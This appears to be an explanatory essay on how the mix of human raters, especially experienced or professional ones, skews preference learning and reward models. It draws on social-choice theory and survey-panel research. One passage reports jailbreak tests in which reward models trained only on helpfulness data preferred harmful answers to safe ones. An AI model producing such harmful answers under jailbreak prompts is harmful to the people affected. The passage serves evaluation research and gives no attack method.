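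A better formula can't fully solve this problem either. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that no method can always recover the average value of each answer from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. A choice of A over B doesn't show how much the person cared. Experienced raters' choices are harder to interpret, since a veteran may choose A every time out of strong conviction or because the guidelines require it.

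### More than two answers

With more than two answers, the order of the scores depends on how each answer does against all the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity. They prove that when there is hidden context, preference learning ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that a rater prefers an answer to the alternatives. The name comes from a voting rule in which candidates earn a point for every rival that a voter ranks below them.

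The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. Shirali and colleagues show that the same result holds when developers draw some answers more often than others, except that wins against the common answers count for more. Real training has limited data, and reward models must score new answers from patterns in old ones, so the Borda count only approximates what they learn. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that elections have a fixed list of candidates, while a chatbot's possible answers are practically endless and change during training.

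Borda counts can give a minority its way. Add a third answer, C, with the same 300 words as A but in one unbroken paragraph. Ordinary users rank the answers B, A, C and make 60% of the comparisons. Experienced raters rank them A, C, B and make the other 40%. If everyone always chooses according to their ranking, the results are:

| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
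| A (formatted) | – | 40% | 100% | 70% |
| B (two sentences) | 60% | – | 60% | 60% |
| C (one long paragraph) | 0% | 40% | – | 20% |

B beats each of the others by 60 to 40, but A has the highest average win rate and so gets the highest score. Voting theorists call an option that wins every head-to-head contest, as B does, a Condorcet winner, and the Borda count is known for sometimes failing to pick such an option. Every rater prefers A to C, an answer that nobody ranked first, and this raises A's average. If C made up less than a fifth of the answers drawn for comparison, B would get the highest score.

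Shirali and colleagues give an even more sensitive example. Two equally large groups prefer different answers, and a third answer is neither group's favorite. Raising the third answer's share of the draws from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two scores higher. The effect of a given mix of raters therefore depends partly on which answers a developer shows them.

The blend can also suit nobody very well. In another example from Gölz and colleagues, one third of people strongly prefer long summaries, one third strongly prefer short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. Medium summaries win about 50.3% of comparisons against each alternative, so they get the top score despite having the lowest average value. The researchers say the fitted reward model represents a "mythical" user, whose tastes best explain the pooled choices but may not match any real person's.

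Siththaranjan and colleagues also saw blending in real reward models trained on Anthropic's comparisons, in which raters had judged some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the helpfulness data preferred the harmful answer to a safe one for 52% of the prompts, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness data and 25% for a model trained on both. The difference here came from the raters' instructions rather than their experience, but a reward model cannot distinguish the two if its data record neither.

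### When experience does no harm

If experienced raters and ordinary users have the same tastes, it doesn't matter which group supplies most of the ratings. If both groups pick A 40% of the time, the pooled rate is 40% whatever the mix of raters. Finding out whether their tastes differ requires studies of people, because the mathematics only gives the consequences of a difference.

Raters can also differ in how carefully they choose, and this need not change the order of the scores. Liu and colleagues describe a common model that multiplies the score gap by a consistency parameter for each rater. Suppose everyone agrees that A is 1 point better than B. A careful rater with a parameter of 2 picks A 88% of the time, and a distracted one with a parameter of 0.5 picks it 62% of the time, so any mix of the two still puts A ahead. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a related result for many answers,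 that preference learning ranks them by their average value if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. The result does not hold for some unusual distributions.

The errors have to be unrelated to the answers, though. A tired rater who picks at random adds harmless noise, but one who picks the longer answer whenever she is unsure adds a preference for length. Even when the mix of raters doesn't change which answer ranks higher, it may change the size of the gap. If experienced raters pick A 70% of the time and ordinary users pick it 55%, every mix of the two groups favors A. With a penalty of 0.1, however, the final odds for A range from about 7 to 1 if only users rate to about 4,800 to 1 if only experienced raters do.

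Experience could also improve the data, for example if experienced raters are better at noticing false claims. Adjusting the scores to match ordinary users' choices would then remove useful information about accuracy along with any unusual preference for headings.

### What reweighting can correct

The obvious correction is post-stratification by experience, which weights each group to match its share of users. Each comparison's weight is the share its group should have divided by the share it has. Suppose 8,000 of a developer's 10,000 comparisons come from experienced raters, who should count for 10%. Each of their comparisons gets a weight of 0.10 / 0.80 = 0.125, and each of the 2,000 from ordinary raters gets 0.90 / 0.20 = 4.5. Training then minimizes the weighted penalty, the pooled rate becomes 43%, and the score gap has the right sign.

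The weighting makes the result less precise, because most of it now depends on 2,000 comparisons. Survey statisticians measure this loss with the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 10,000² / 40,625, so the developer has paid for 10,000 comparisons but gets the precision of about 2,460 unweighted ones, and the margin of error roughly doubles. The true loss may be larger, because this formula is meant for independent comparisons, and a hundred choices from one person provide less information about the public than one choice from each of a hundred people.

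Reweighting also requires the developer to know how experienced each rater is. PRISM has no such record, so nobody could calculate these weights for it.

As with age groups, the correction can also fail if the ordinary raters in the data are not typical. If they pick A 55% of the time instead of 40%, the reweighted rate is 56.5%, and A still wins. The correction gives the right order here only if they pick A less than about 48% of the time.

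Researchers have developed more flexible ways to weight data. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) weights the data for reward models trained on human preferences from a mixture of sources. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) estimates how the model would change if each pair counted for more or less, calculates the weights that should produce a desired change, and then retrains the model. A developer might be able to use methods like these to steer a reward model towards a small set of choices by ordinary users without knowing how experienced the other raters were, but it would still need to collect those choices from people typical of its users.

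Aouad and colleagues instead change the training penalty so that it counts only whether the model predicts the right winner. If tastes are spread symmetrically around the average, this ranks the answers correctly by their average value. In a simulation with artificial personas based on real people, it reduced disagreement with the population's preferences from 12% to 8%. But the method assumes that raters are a random draw from the population, so it can't correct for experienced raters supplying too much of the data.

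### When a small panel chooses for everyone

A small team of raters can skew a reward model by chance, even if its members are typical. Suppose each user has a settled preference, and 40% prefer A. A team of 20 people picked at random will contain a majority for A about 13% of the time, and a team of 200 will contain one well under 1% of the time. Collecting more comparisons from the same 20 people doesn't reduce the risk, because it only measures their preferences more precisely.

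Kirk and colleagues ran a simulation of this kind with PRISM's American and British participants. They repeatedly drew a panel, gave everyone the model that the panel had rated highest on average, and calculated how highly various groups had rated that model. Some panels were 10, 20, 50 or 100 people drawn at random from the whole national sample. Others were 100 people from a single group, such as men, white people or those over 45.

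Smaller panels were more likely to choose a model that people liked less. In the American data, all-male panels made worse choices than mixed panels of the same size, both for the other participants and for the sample as a whole. All-white panels seemed to do slightly better than mixed ones by the average rating of the whole sample, but their choices were worse for non-white participants. The average across all users can therefore be good even when a minority is worse off.

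The simulation supports the general point that the choice of raters affects other people, but it doesn't show how large the effect of experienced raters would be. The panels chose among 21 existing models rather than training a new one, and the researchers grouped people by demographic traits rather than by how much rating they had done. The groups also talked about different things, so a panel may have chosen a model that was good at its favorite topics.

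In the American data, participants rated even the most popular model highest only 45% of the time on average when it was among the models shown. No panel, however chosen, could therefore have picked a model that suited most people best.

One response is to train a system that can give different answers to different known groups of users, even if the groups overlap. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) did this in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* and tested the system on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison from each person. For the worst-served group, the best single mix of coffees would have been 8% more satisfying on average than what the system served. The figure was 28% for a method that served everyone the same mix. Their guarantee assumes that each person is drawn at random from the system's users and gives one comparison, so it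 would not hold for data that came mostly from 20 busy raters.

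## Professional respondents in survey panels

Survey researchers worried about people who answer questions for money long before developers began paying people to compare chatbot answers. Their studies often record how many paid surveys each person has taken, but those surveys covered topics such as politics, shopping and health, so the studies can only suggest how experienced raters might judge AI answers.

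### How many surveys make a professional?

A professional respondent takes many paid surveys, often through several panels, but researchers disagree about how many surveys qualify. Hillygus, Jackson and Young (2014), in *Professional respondents in non-probability online panels*, found that some studies set the threshold at four surveys a month and others at 30, while others counted panel memberships or years in a panel. Greenbook, a trade publication for market researchers, also sees no universal cut-off, partly because people with flexible schedules can honestly complete more surveys than people with full-time jobs.

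The choice of threshold greatly affects who counts as a professional. *Research on “Professional Respondents” in Nonprobability Panels* (Hansen, Bilgen and Dutwin, 2023) reports a survey by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. NORC asked 5,855 members of opt-in panels and 3,331 members of its own probability panel how many surveys they had completed in the past 30 days. The median was 10 for the opt-in members and 3 for NORC's. A typical opt-in member is therefore a professional by the lower threshold but falls far short of the higher one. Opt-in members averaged more than five surveys a week, at least twice their median, so some must take far more than the rest.

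A few people can therefore supply a large share of the answers. Hillygus and colleagues cite a 2006 industry study in which fewer than 1% of the members of America's ten largest panels completed 34% of the questionnaires. Work on Mechanical Turk is less concentrated, but *Tapped out or barely tapped* (Robinson, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2019) found that the most active 5.7% of workers completed 42% of the tasks in the study's records. This group numbered fewer than 5,000 Americans in a typical year.

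Researchers add to the imbalance when they admit only workers with at least 100 completed tasks, a common rule that excludes about 35% of the pool. Dropping the rule barely helps. When Robinson and colleagues opened a study to everyone, 63% of participants had completed more than 5,000 tasks, although only 11% of all workers had. Newcomers took part in large numbers only when the researchers excluded highly experienced workers. A developer who opened a rating task to everyone on such a site would probably also get mostly experienced workers.

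### What the browsing records show

Most figures on how often people take surveys are self-reported, and respondents who suspect that researchers dislike frequent survey-takers have a reason to underreport. One group of researchers avoided this problem by collecting web browsing records from 3,886 Americans who had taken their surveys in 2018 and 2019. They recruited 707 through Facebook advertisements, 957 through the polling company YouGov, and 2,222 through Lucid (now Cint), which gathers respondents from many other companies. The records covered up to three months and about 96 million page visits.

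The researchers identified survey sites by starting from a published list of questionnaire software and adding every site with "survey" in its address. Two assistants also checked the 500 sites that each sample visited most. The researchers counted visits to find surveys, answer questions or collect rewards, because many sites combine all three.

Their main definition of a professional was someone who averaged more than 100 visits to survey sites per day they were online. That is far fewer than 100 surveys, since a single survey can involve many visits. They also tried two other definitions, based on whether survey sites took up more than half of a person's visits or more than half of their browsing time.

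| | Facebook | YouGov | Lucid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all visits that went to survey sites | 10.2% | 23.9% | 54.6% |
| Share of browsing time spent on survey sites | 8.7% | 18.2% | 43.0% |
| Professionals: over 100 survey visits a day | 1.7% | 7.6% | 34.7% |
| Professionals by any of the three definitions | 11.9% | 16.6% | 71.4% |
| Tried to take a questionnaire more than once | 26.7% | 15.3% | 71.5% |

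Professionals were seven times as common in the Facebook sample under the broadest definition as under the narrowest. The source of the sample matters at least as much, since under either definition the share of professionals at Lucid was more than four times the share at YouGov. "Online survey participants" can therefore mean very different groups of people, and the same may be true of "crowdworkers" in papers about AI.

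These figures could be too high. Only 16% of the people who arrived through Lucid agreed to share their records for up to $25, and people who take surveys for money may have been more willing to accept. The researchers weighted the samples to match everyone who had been asked, but weights can't correct for a difference in motive. They also calculated how low the shares might be if professionals had been more likely to agree. By the narrowest definition, the lower limits were about 1% for Facebook, 5% for YouGov and 20% for Lucid.

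The most worrying result was how many people went back to a questionnaire they had already opened. The researchers counted a return only if it came at least an hour later and the person had opened something else in between. In the Lucid sample, 85% of professionals, meaning people who spent more than half their browsing time on survey sites, had done this at least once, compared with 45% of the others. At YouGov the figures were 69% and 8%. The professionals also returned to a larger share of the questionnaires they opened, so opening more questionnaires does not fully explain the difference.

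The records show attempts rather than completed surveys, and many survey sites block second entries. But if a rater gets in twice, she will appear in the data as two people who agree. *Data Quality Hub*, a 2026 project that tracks the quality of online studies, lists repeat submissions as one of its three main concerns, along with inattention and answers written by AI.

### Careless earners or practised respondents?

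Survey researchers have two rival views of professional respondents. In one, they want the most money for the least effort, so they satisfice by rushing, skipping questions or straightlining (choosing the same answer all the way down a page). In the other, they are practised respondents who treat surveys as a job, understand how surveys work, and answer carefully because they want to be paid and invited back.

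Both accounts assume, correctly, that professionals care about money. Silber, Stadtmüller and Cernat (2023), in *Comparing participation motives of professional and non-professional respondents*, surveyed 407 members of a German online panel and 1,137 people contacted by address. The panel members' main reasons for taking part were the topic and the payment, while the others mostly named the topic and the purpose of the study.

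People who answer surveys for money don't necessarily answer badly. In *Professional Respondents in Opt-in Online Panels*, Zhang, Antoun and colleagues (2019) sorted the respondents to four American surveys into novices, average respondents and professionals. The surveys ran from 2008 to 2011 and had about 2,400 respondents each. The professionals were the most likely to say they had joined a panel for money, yet the novices gave the most low-quality answers. Practice may have made the professionals better, or careless novices may quit, or panels may remove them, before they become professionals.

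Matthijsse, De Leeuw and Hox (2015), in *Internet panels, professional respondents, and data quality*, also concluded that professional respondents were no great threat to data quality. They analysed 19 panels covering 90% of participants in online market research in the Netherlands, and found four types of respondent, ranging from professional to altruistic. About 17% of the respondents were professionals, according to a summary by Sandorf, Persson and Broberg (2020) in *Using an Integrated Choice and Latent Variable Model to Understand the Impact*. The professionals finished slightly faster than the rest but were no more likely to satisfice, or take shortcuts in answering.

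De Leeuw later looked for such types in LISS, a Dutch panel whose members were drawn at random. Such a panel is a useful test because nobody can sign up just to earn money. For *Professional respondents in panels* (2015), she and Frederick Conrad asked 6,182 members why they took surveys, how many other panels they belonged to, and whether they did other things while answering. They planned to compare the types' data quality and dropout rates.

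Professionals differ from other respondents most consistently in speed, but the difference is hard to interpret. In the browsing study, the median professional finished 7% faster than other respondents at Lucid, 13% faster in the Facebook sample and 19% faster at YouGov. They may have been careless or just familiar with the format. *Comparing Health Survey Data Cost and Quality Between Amazon's Mechanical Turk and Ipsos' KnowledgePanel* (2024) shows that faster respondents aren't necessarily more careless. KnowledgePanel's members took little more than half as long as Mechanical Turk workers to complete the same health survey, yet they answered similar questions more consistently and were far less likely to report having a made-up illness.

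Straightlining is also ambiguous. As Gallup points out, a person may give the same answer repeatedly because she means it. Straightlining was somewhat more common among professionals in the browsing study, but the difference was statistically significant only at YouGov and only under the main definition.

A better test is whether people give the same answer when they see the same question again. The browsing study included 239 such comparisons, and on average professionals' answers were as stable as everyone else's. Stability differed significantly on 38 of the questions, about three times as many as chance would produce, but professionals were not consistently less stable.

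Robinson and colleagues found signs of both careless work for money and skill gained through practice. In two studies, they compared Mechanical Turk workers who had completed fewer than 50 tasks with workers who had completed at least 100. The experienced workers took about 12 or 13 minutes, and the newcomers took about 18. Roughly 80% of each group passed all four attention checks in the first study, but the experienced workers did better in the second, with 91% passing compared with 79% of the newcomers.

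The workers also answered a personality questionnaire that included pairs of opposites, such as being organised and being disorganised. In the first study, 12% of the experienced workers contradicted themselves so often that their answers looked close to random, compared with 4% of the newcomers. A larger share of the experienced workers was also in the most consistent category (38%, compared with 32%). Both differences were in the same direction in the second study. An average would hide this split between veterans who are very careful and those who barely read the questions. Some of the careful ones may have already known the questionnaire.

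### Good answers that are still different

None of these checks can detect a difference in taste. A rater who always prefers the 300-word answer about the wine stain could read every word, pass every attention check and make the same choice a month later. If experienced raters do as well as anyone on these checks, a developer has less reason to worry about random errors, but still doesn't know whether ordinary users would share their preferences.

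Hillygus and colleagues asked 1,000 Americans from YouGov's panel about politics during the 2010 congressional elections, and found large differences in political knowledge and interest between frequent survey takers and other respondents. Among people who had taken at least five surveys in the past four weeks, 53% said they were interested in politics most of the time, compared with 70% of the others. The frequent survey takers were also less likely to say they had voted (76% against 95%) and more likely to call themselves moderate (30% against 20%).

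On these questions, the professionals were closer to the public. Both groups' turnout figures were far above the official one of about 46%, but the less frequent survey-takers were further off. Hillygus and colleagues suspect that people who rarely take surveys took part because they were interested in politics, while professionals did it for the money and would have answered questions on any topic. Removing the professionals would have made the sample even less typical of the public.

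The same could happen with ratings of AI answers. Someone who compares chatbots on a website without being paid probably finds them interesting, whereas a paid rater may have no strong feelings about them. But the Prolific members in the AIMS survey had much more experience of AI than the Ipsos group, so paid participants are not always more typical of the public.

The professionals also skipped more questions, and more often answered "don't know" or typed nonsense. Most of these differences lost statistical significance once Hillygus and colleagues controlled for political knowledge. Professionals also reported putting more effort into the survey, and they were no more likely to straightline. Some of their poor answers may therefore have come from not knowing what to say rather than from laziness. A rater comparing two answers about an unfamiliar subject could also not know which is better,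 but she can usually hide this by picking one.

Older market research is mixed on whether professionals have unusual tastes. Hillygus and colleagues review one study that found professionals less impressed by new products and another that found them more interested in buying them. A third study compared members of several panels with other respondents on 3,054 measures and found significant differences on only 4.6%, about what chance would produce at the usual 5% threshold. The browsing study likewise found few consistent differences in demographics or politics. The professionals in its Lucid sample were older and more conservative than the other respondents there, but these differences did not appear in all three samples.

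Choosing between two options is closer to a rater's work, and Robinson and colleagues' data show a striking difference on one such task. They asked workers to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people and choose between two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain, while the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Some workers read a version that described the same outcomes in terms of deaths.

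| Chose the certain option | Experienced workers | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| First study, described as lives saved | 77% | 61% |
| First study, described as deaths | 48% | 30% |
| Second study, described as lives saved | 76% | 64% |
| Second study, described as deaths | 44% | 28% |

The change in wording affected both groups by about the same amount, so the newcomers' answers don't look like careless clicking. But the experienced workers chose the certain option more often in every comparison, by 12 to 19 percentage points. If these choices were ratings, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the first row would put the certain option 1.2 points ahead for the experienced workers and 0.4 for the newcomers.

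Robinson and colleagues designed the studies to check whether well-known experiments still work with newcomers, not to explain this gap. Earlier exposure could partly explain it, because 32% of the experienced workers in the first study had seen the disease problem before, compared with 2% of the newcomers. But the newcomers were also more often Christian (54% against 38%) and less often Democrats (31% against 48%), so the gap could come from conditioning, selection or both.

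Sandorf and colleagues tested more directly whether experience affects preferences. They asked 2,014 members of a Swedish panel to make eight choices each between electricity contracts. People could keep their existing terms or accept limits on their electricity use in return for money. The researchers fitted a model from the same family as Bradley-Terry. They had the panel's records of each member's activity, so they did not have to rely on members' memory.

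The records showed two kinds of professional. "Hyperactive" members completed many surveys a month and finished a large share of those they received. "Experienced" members had belonged to the panel for years and completed many surveys in total. The two traits were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.03, and neither was strongly related to how long people took or how much effort they reported.

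The more hyperactive members also chose less predictably, while the more experienced ones chose more predictably. If an average member would pick the better of two contracts 73% of the time, then by the model's estimates a member one unit higher on the hyperactivity scale would pick it 71% of the time, and a member one unit higher on the experience scale 76%. These effects are small, but if raters behave the same way, long-serving ones would have slightly more influence on a reward model than their number of comparisons alone would give them.

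The evidence that hyperactive members wanted different things was weaker. They seemed more willing to give up their existing contract, but this result was not statistically significant at the 5% level. Sandorf and colleagues suggest that these members may have worried about being removed from the panel if they kept choosing the default. A rater with the same worry might avoid calling a tie, even when she saw no difference between two answers.

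Even here, the effects of experience are still mixed up with differences between people. Hyperactive members were more often young men in permanent jobs, whereas the Dutch professionals were more often women and unemployed, so researchers can't adjust for a single typical professional background. Sandorf and colleagues also observed each person's choices in only one survey. Long-standing members may have become more consistent with practice, or less consistent members may have left the panel years earlier.

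## How taking surveys changes later answers

Studies of panel conditioning try to isolate the effect of practice by comparing people who have answered a survey before with similar people who haven't. Most find that earlier surveys change later answers only a little. Raters may change more, because their work is far more repetitive than any survey panel and a developer can tell them that their answers are wrong.

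### Reflection, satisficing and social desirability

Reflection is one of the three mechanisms researchers usually use to explain panel conditioning. Someone who can't say whether antibiotics kill viruses may look it up or argue about it afterwards, and come to the next survey with more knowledge and firmer opinions. If reflection is at work, people should answer faster, say "don't know" less often and get more answers right. Reflection can also change what people do. Cornesse and colleagues describe an employment survey whose unemployed members increasingly joined government job programmes. Official records confirmed that they had joined, and the effect grew with each further round of questions.

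Satisficing predicts worse answers, because with practice people can learn which answers make a survey shorter. Halpern-Manners suggests that some people may say in their second General Social Survey interview that they have no job, to avoid the many questions it asks workers about their jobs. Satisficing also predicts more speeding and straightlining.

Social desirability, the wish to look good, could change later answers in either direction. People who admit to something embarrassing and suffer no consequences may be franker next time. But a question can also remind people that others disapprove of what they do, and they may then stop doing it or just stop admitting it. Cornesse and colleagues cite one experiment in which earlier questions made people more likely to report drunk driving and minor theft, and another in which they made people less likely to report drinking, smoking and drug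 use.

In *Panel Conditioning in a Mixed-Mode Probability Panel*, Kraemer, Koßmann and colleagues looked for signs of all three mechanisms in the GESIS Panel, a random sample of German-speaking adults. They compared 3,273 experienced members with 1,447 new ones in late 2016. The experienced members answered faster and said "don't know" less often, as reflection predicts, but more of them sped through the questions. The researchers excluded these speeders when comparing response times, so that they would not mistake carelessness for familiarity. The groups did not differ significantly in straightlining, dodging follow-up questions or giving socially desirable answers. A later study of the same panel, *Panel Conditioning in A Probability-based Longitudinal study* (2024), also found its largest difference in speeding, which was 6 percentage points more common among highly experienced members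 than among those with little experience.

### How people who quit can distort the comparison

Suppose half of a survey's new participants follow politics closely. Two years later, 80% of them agree to a second interview, but only 50% of the others do. Of every 100 original participants, 65 return, and 40 of those 65 (about 62%) follow politics closely. The returning group would differ from a fresh sample by 12 points because less interested people dropped out, even though nobody changed. A researcher might wrongly conclude that the first interview had made people more political.

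Weighting solves this problem only if the researcher has measured whatever made people quit. A rotating panel, in which a new group joins at every round, works better. In the General Social Survey, Halpern-Manners compared returning participants only with newcomers who later came back themselves. In the example, 62% of the newcomers kept in the comparison would follow politics, the same share as in the returning group. But researchers must wait another round to find out which newcomers come back.

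The method also assumes that the same kinds of people quit from both groups. Halpern-Manners tested this with traits such as age, party and health, and found no sign that they predicted quitting differently in the two groups. He also compared answers to 19 questions that neither group had seen before. Only one differed significantly, which is what chance would produce.

Of the 297 questions that returning participants had seen before, 35 showed a significant difference between the two groups at the 5% level, while chance alone would produce about 15. After a correction for the number of tests, 18 differences remained, of which one or two are probably false alarms. The table gives some examples from the full set.

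| | Second interview | First interview |
|---|---|---|
| Refused to give information about their phone | 1.2% | 7.9% |
| Refused to report their income | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Thought public assistance for Black Americans was about right | 53.5% | 43.6% |
| Thought people had a right to make hateful speeches in public | 67.1% | 60.8% |
| Thought sex before marriage was always or almost always wrong | 34.9% | 30.8% |
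| Correctly answered a question about antibiotics | 65.6% | 59.4% |
| Correctly answered a question about plate tectonics | 91.3% | 87.2% |

The drop in refusals suggests that people came to trust the survey. The better science scores fit the idea that the first interview made people reflect, although none of them individually remained significant after the correction. The differences in opinion are harder to explain. Returning participants were more tolerant of hateful speech but stricter about sex, and many equally sensitive questions showed no difference. Halpern-Manners also picked his examples partly because the differences stood out, so some probably overstate the true effect. The published version of this work, *Panel Conditioning in the General Social Survey* (Halpern-Manners, Warren and Torche, 2017), concludes that conditioning affects at least some of the survey's questions. If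 so, a single interview two years earlier was enough to change people's answers.

### Panels with frequent surveys

Members of Pew's American Trends Panel take about two surveys a month, and those who joined in 2014 had taken 58 on average by October 2020. In November 2019 all members received a survey about the news. Pew then randomly chose 1,000 of them to get no more questions about the news until the following August, and invited the other 10,855 to six more surveys about it. Pew Research Center's *Measuring the Risks of Panel Conditioning in Survey Research* (2021) reports that 50% of the frequently surveyed group then said they followed government and current affairs most of the time, compared with 57% of the less frequently surveyed group.

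Pew's researchers think that people stopped exaggerating how much news they followed as they came to trust the panel. That is plausible, but Pew had no record of how much news anyone followed. People may also have grown tired of the questions, as the researchers acknowledge, or adopted a stricter idea of what "most of the time" means. The experiment is good evidence that repeated questions changed the answers, but it doesn't show that the new answers were more accurate.

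Other answers changed sooner or not at all. Among brand-new members, 24% said they discussed politics nearly every day, compared with 18% of the existing members who had received fewer news surveys. Asking existing members more often made no further difference. The comparison between new and existing members relied on weights to correct for people who had quit, so it is weaker evidence than the random experiment. New members were also slightly less likely to be registered to vote, which suggests that joining the panel prompted some people to register. Party identification did not differ significantly in any of 20 comparisons between newer and longer-standing members.

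NORC found even less conditioning in AmeriSpeak, its own probability panel. Bilgen and Dutwin (2023), in *Panel Conditioning*, describe a survey that members took twice, almost a year apart. In the first round, newer and longer-standing members showed no significant differences in political interest or political knowledge. The second round showed little sign that people had begun to skip questions, give the same answer to a whole series of questions or express more extreme opinions. Bilgen and Dutwin conclude that conditioning in panels like theirs is "not a major, nor even minor, concern", though they advise caution with repeated knowledge questions. NORC has an interest in that conclusion because it runs the panel for clients. Its comparison of newer and longer-standing members also adjusted only for demographic traits linked to quitting.

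Dutch research also suggests that conditioning depends on the type of question. Toepoel, Das and van Soest, in *Relating Question Type to Panel Conditioning*, put nine questions to 981 trained panel members and 2,809 people who were new to surveys, and found conditioning mainly in questions that tested knowledge. Another Dutch comparison looked at difficult questions about attitudes and preferences. New respondents said "don't know" significantly more often than trained ones, but among people who did answer, the two groups' preferences did not differ systematically, apart from small differences among people with little education. Of all the survey findings, this is the most reassuring about whether practice changes preferences.

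### Repeated topics and short gaps

Cornesse and colleagues' experiment gives a different impression, because the extra weekly surveys were mostly about one subject, the COVID-19 pandemic. The researchers later compared the answers of members who had and had not received them:

| Type of question | Tests | Significant differences before correction |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned COVID-19 | 22 | 8 (36%) |
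| Repeated from the weekly surveys without mentioning COVID-19 | 29 | 6 (21%) |
| Unrelated to the weekly surveys | 61 | 7 (11%) |

Only five of the 21 differences remained significant after a strict correction for multiple tests and adjustments for demographic traits, but four of those five were on questions about COVID-19. The weekly participants felt less personally threatened by the virus, by 0.8 points on an 11-point scale, and thought they were less likely to catch it, but they were more concerned about it in general. Months of questions on one subject seem to have changed participants' opinions about it, though not all in the same direction, and left most of their other opinions unchanged.

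*Satisficing Response Behavior Across Time* (Kraemer, Silber and colleagues, 2023) found that members of a German opt-in panel became neither more nor less likely to take shortcuts as they answered more surveys. The shortcuts were picking the first option, agreeing with any statement and saying "don't know". The finding held whether members were randomly assigned to take the six surveys monthly or about every three months. Some members received the same test questions every time, while others received them only in the last survey, which separates practice with particular questions from practice with surveys in general. The shortcuts appeared in every survey and changed some results by 15% or more. However, everyone already belonged to a commercial panel, so some may have learned their shortcuts years before.

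Burgard, Bosnjak and Wedderhoff (2020) provide the best overall estimate in *Conditioning Effects in Panel Studies*, which combines 154 comparisons of experienced and new participants from 19 reports. They included only sensitive questions, such as those about drug use or sexual behaviour, because they expected social desirability to matter most there. The average effects for both attitudes and behaviour were very small and not statistically significant.

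Effects in opposite directions can average out to near zero. In some of the studies with medium or large effects, experienced participants gave more socially desirable answers, while in others they gave less desirable ones. Burgard and colleagues therefore also analysed the size of the differences regardless of direction. The differences were smaller when the surveys were further apart, which matches an experiment by Halpern-Manners and two colleagues in which earlier questions changed answers a month later but not a year later. The number of earlier surveys was not clearly related to the size of the differences. But in about half of the comparisons, the experienced group had taken part only once before, so the analysis provides little evidence about what happens after fifty surveys, let alone after the thousands of comparisons a professional rater may make.

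### Crowdworkers who know the experiment

Psychologists also worry that crowdworkers' familiarity with experiments could spoil the results, because many experiments depend on participants not knowing what the researcher is testing. Chandler, Mueller and Paolacci (2014) showed in *Nonnaïveté among Amazon Mechanical Turk workers* that the same workers often take part in several related experiments.

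Chandler, Paolacci and colleagues (2015), in *Using Nonnaive Participants Can Reduce Effect Sizes*, had people complete the same 12 tasks twice, a few days, a week or a month apart. The experimental effects were markedly smaller the second time. They shrank most when people received a different version of the task the second time, perhaps because they could compare the two. Someone who reads the disease problem in terms of lives saved, and a week later in terms of deaths, may notice that the choices are the same and give the same answer.

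Prior exposure doesn't always have this effect. Robinson and colleagues' experienced workers were about as sensitive to the wording as newcomers, although some had seen the problem before. Zwaan, Pecher and colleagues (2017), in *Participant Nonnaiveté and the reproducibility of cognitive psychology*, ran nine well-known experiments twice on the same Mechanical Turk workers, three or four days apart, and found no reduction in any of the effects. Half of the workers saw the same material the second time and half saw new material, but this made no difference.

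Zwaan and colleagues think their effects persisted because the tasks don't reveal their purpose and leave little room for strategy. In one task, people respond to a letter in the middle of a row and are slower when the letters around it are different. Workers often became faster with practice, but different surrounding letters still slowed them down. In the tasks that Chandler, Paolacci and colleagues used, people could use what they had learned in the first round to correct an intuitive answer.

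Choosing between two chatbot answers partly resembles both kinds of task. Raters have time for second thoughts, so a practised rater might realise that she keeps rewarding length and start correcting for it. But if a tidy layout makes an answer seem more accurate without her noticing, a thousand comparisons may not weaken that impression. Neither experiment tested anything like this, and comparing the tasks gives reasons to expect either result.

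### Which survey findings should carry over

Raters will probably get faster with practice, as survey participants do, and may call fewer ties. Fewer ties need not change what the reward model learns. Suppose new raters pick the formatted wine-stain answer 42% of the time, pick the plain one 28% of the time and call a tie 30% of the time. Suppose practised raters pick the formatted answer 54% of the time, pick the plain one 36% of the time and call a tie only 10% of the time. If the developer leaves out the ties, both groups pick the formatted answer 60% of the time, and the reward model learns the same 0.41-point gap between the two answers. In the Dutch preference study, new respondents said "don't know" more often, but this did not hide systematically different preferences, which suggests the same could happen with raters.

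Gains in knowledge should also carry over. A rater who checks medical claims every day will learn some medicine and may reject false answers that she would once have accepted.

Most survey effects are small, but even a small shift can change which answer a reward model ranks higher. If new raters pick A 48% of the time and practice raises this to 54%, A's reward score goes from 0.08 below B's to 0.16 above it. With a weak penalty of 0.1 for drifting from the starting chatbot, the trained chatbot's odds would change from about 2 to 1 for B to about 5 to 1 for A. A shift of six percentage points is similar to some of those in the General Social Survey. It matters most when people are almost evenly divided, as they may well be about length and formatting. If 80% of people preferred A, the same shift would not change which answer ranked higher.

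### Why surveys may understate the effect

None of the survey experiments gave people nearly as much practice at one task as Anthropic's busiest workers had. Sixteen weekly questionnaires of ten minutes each take less than three hours in total, and a full-time rater can spend that long comparing answers in a single morning. Anthropic's busiest workers made roughly 6,500 comparisons each, which would take more than 100 hours at one a minute.

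Survey researchers find the clearest effects when people repeat the same kind of judgement at short intervals, and raters also do this, with gaps of minutes rather than months. The evidence is mixed on whether the effect keeps growing with practice. In the employment survey, every extra round strengthened it, but Pew's members seem to have changed their answers about discussing politics soon after joining, and more surveys made no further difference. If raters are like Pew's members, most of the change could happen in their first week, and a rater with five years' experience would differ little from one hired last month.

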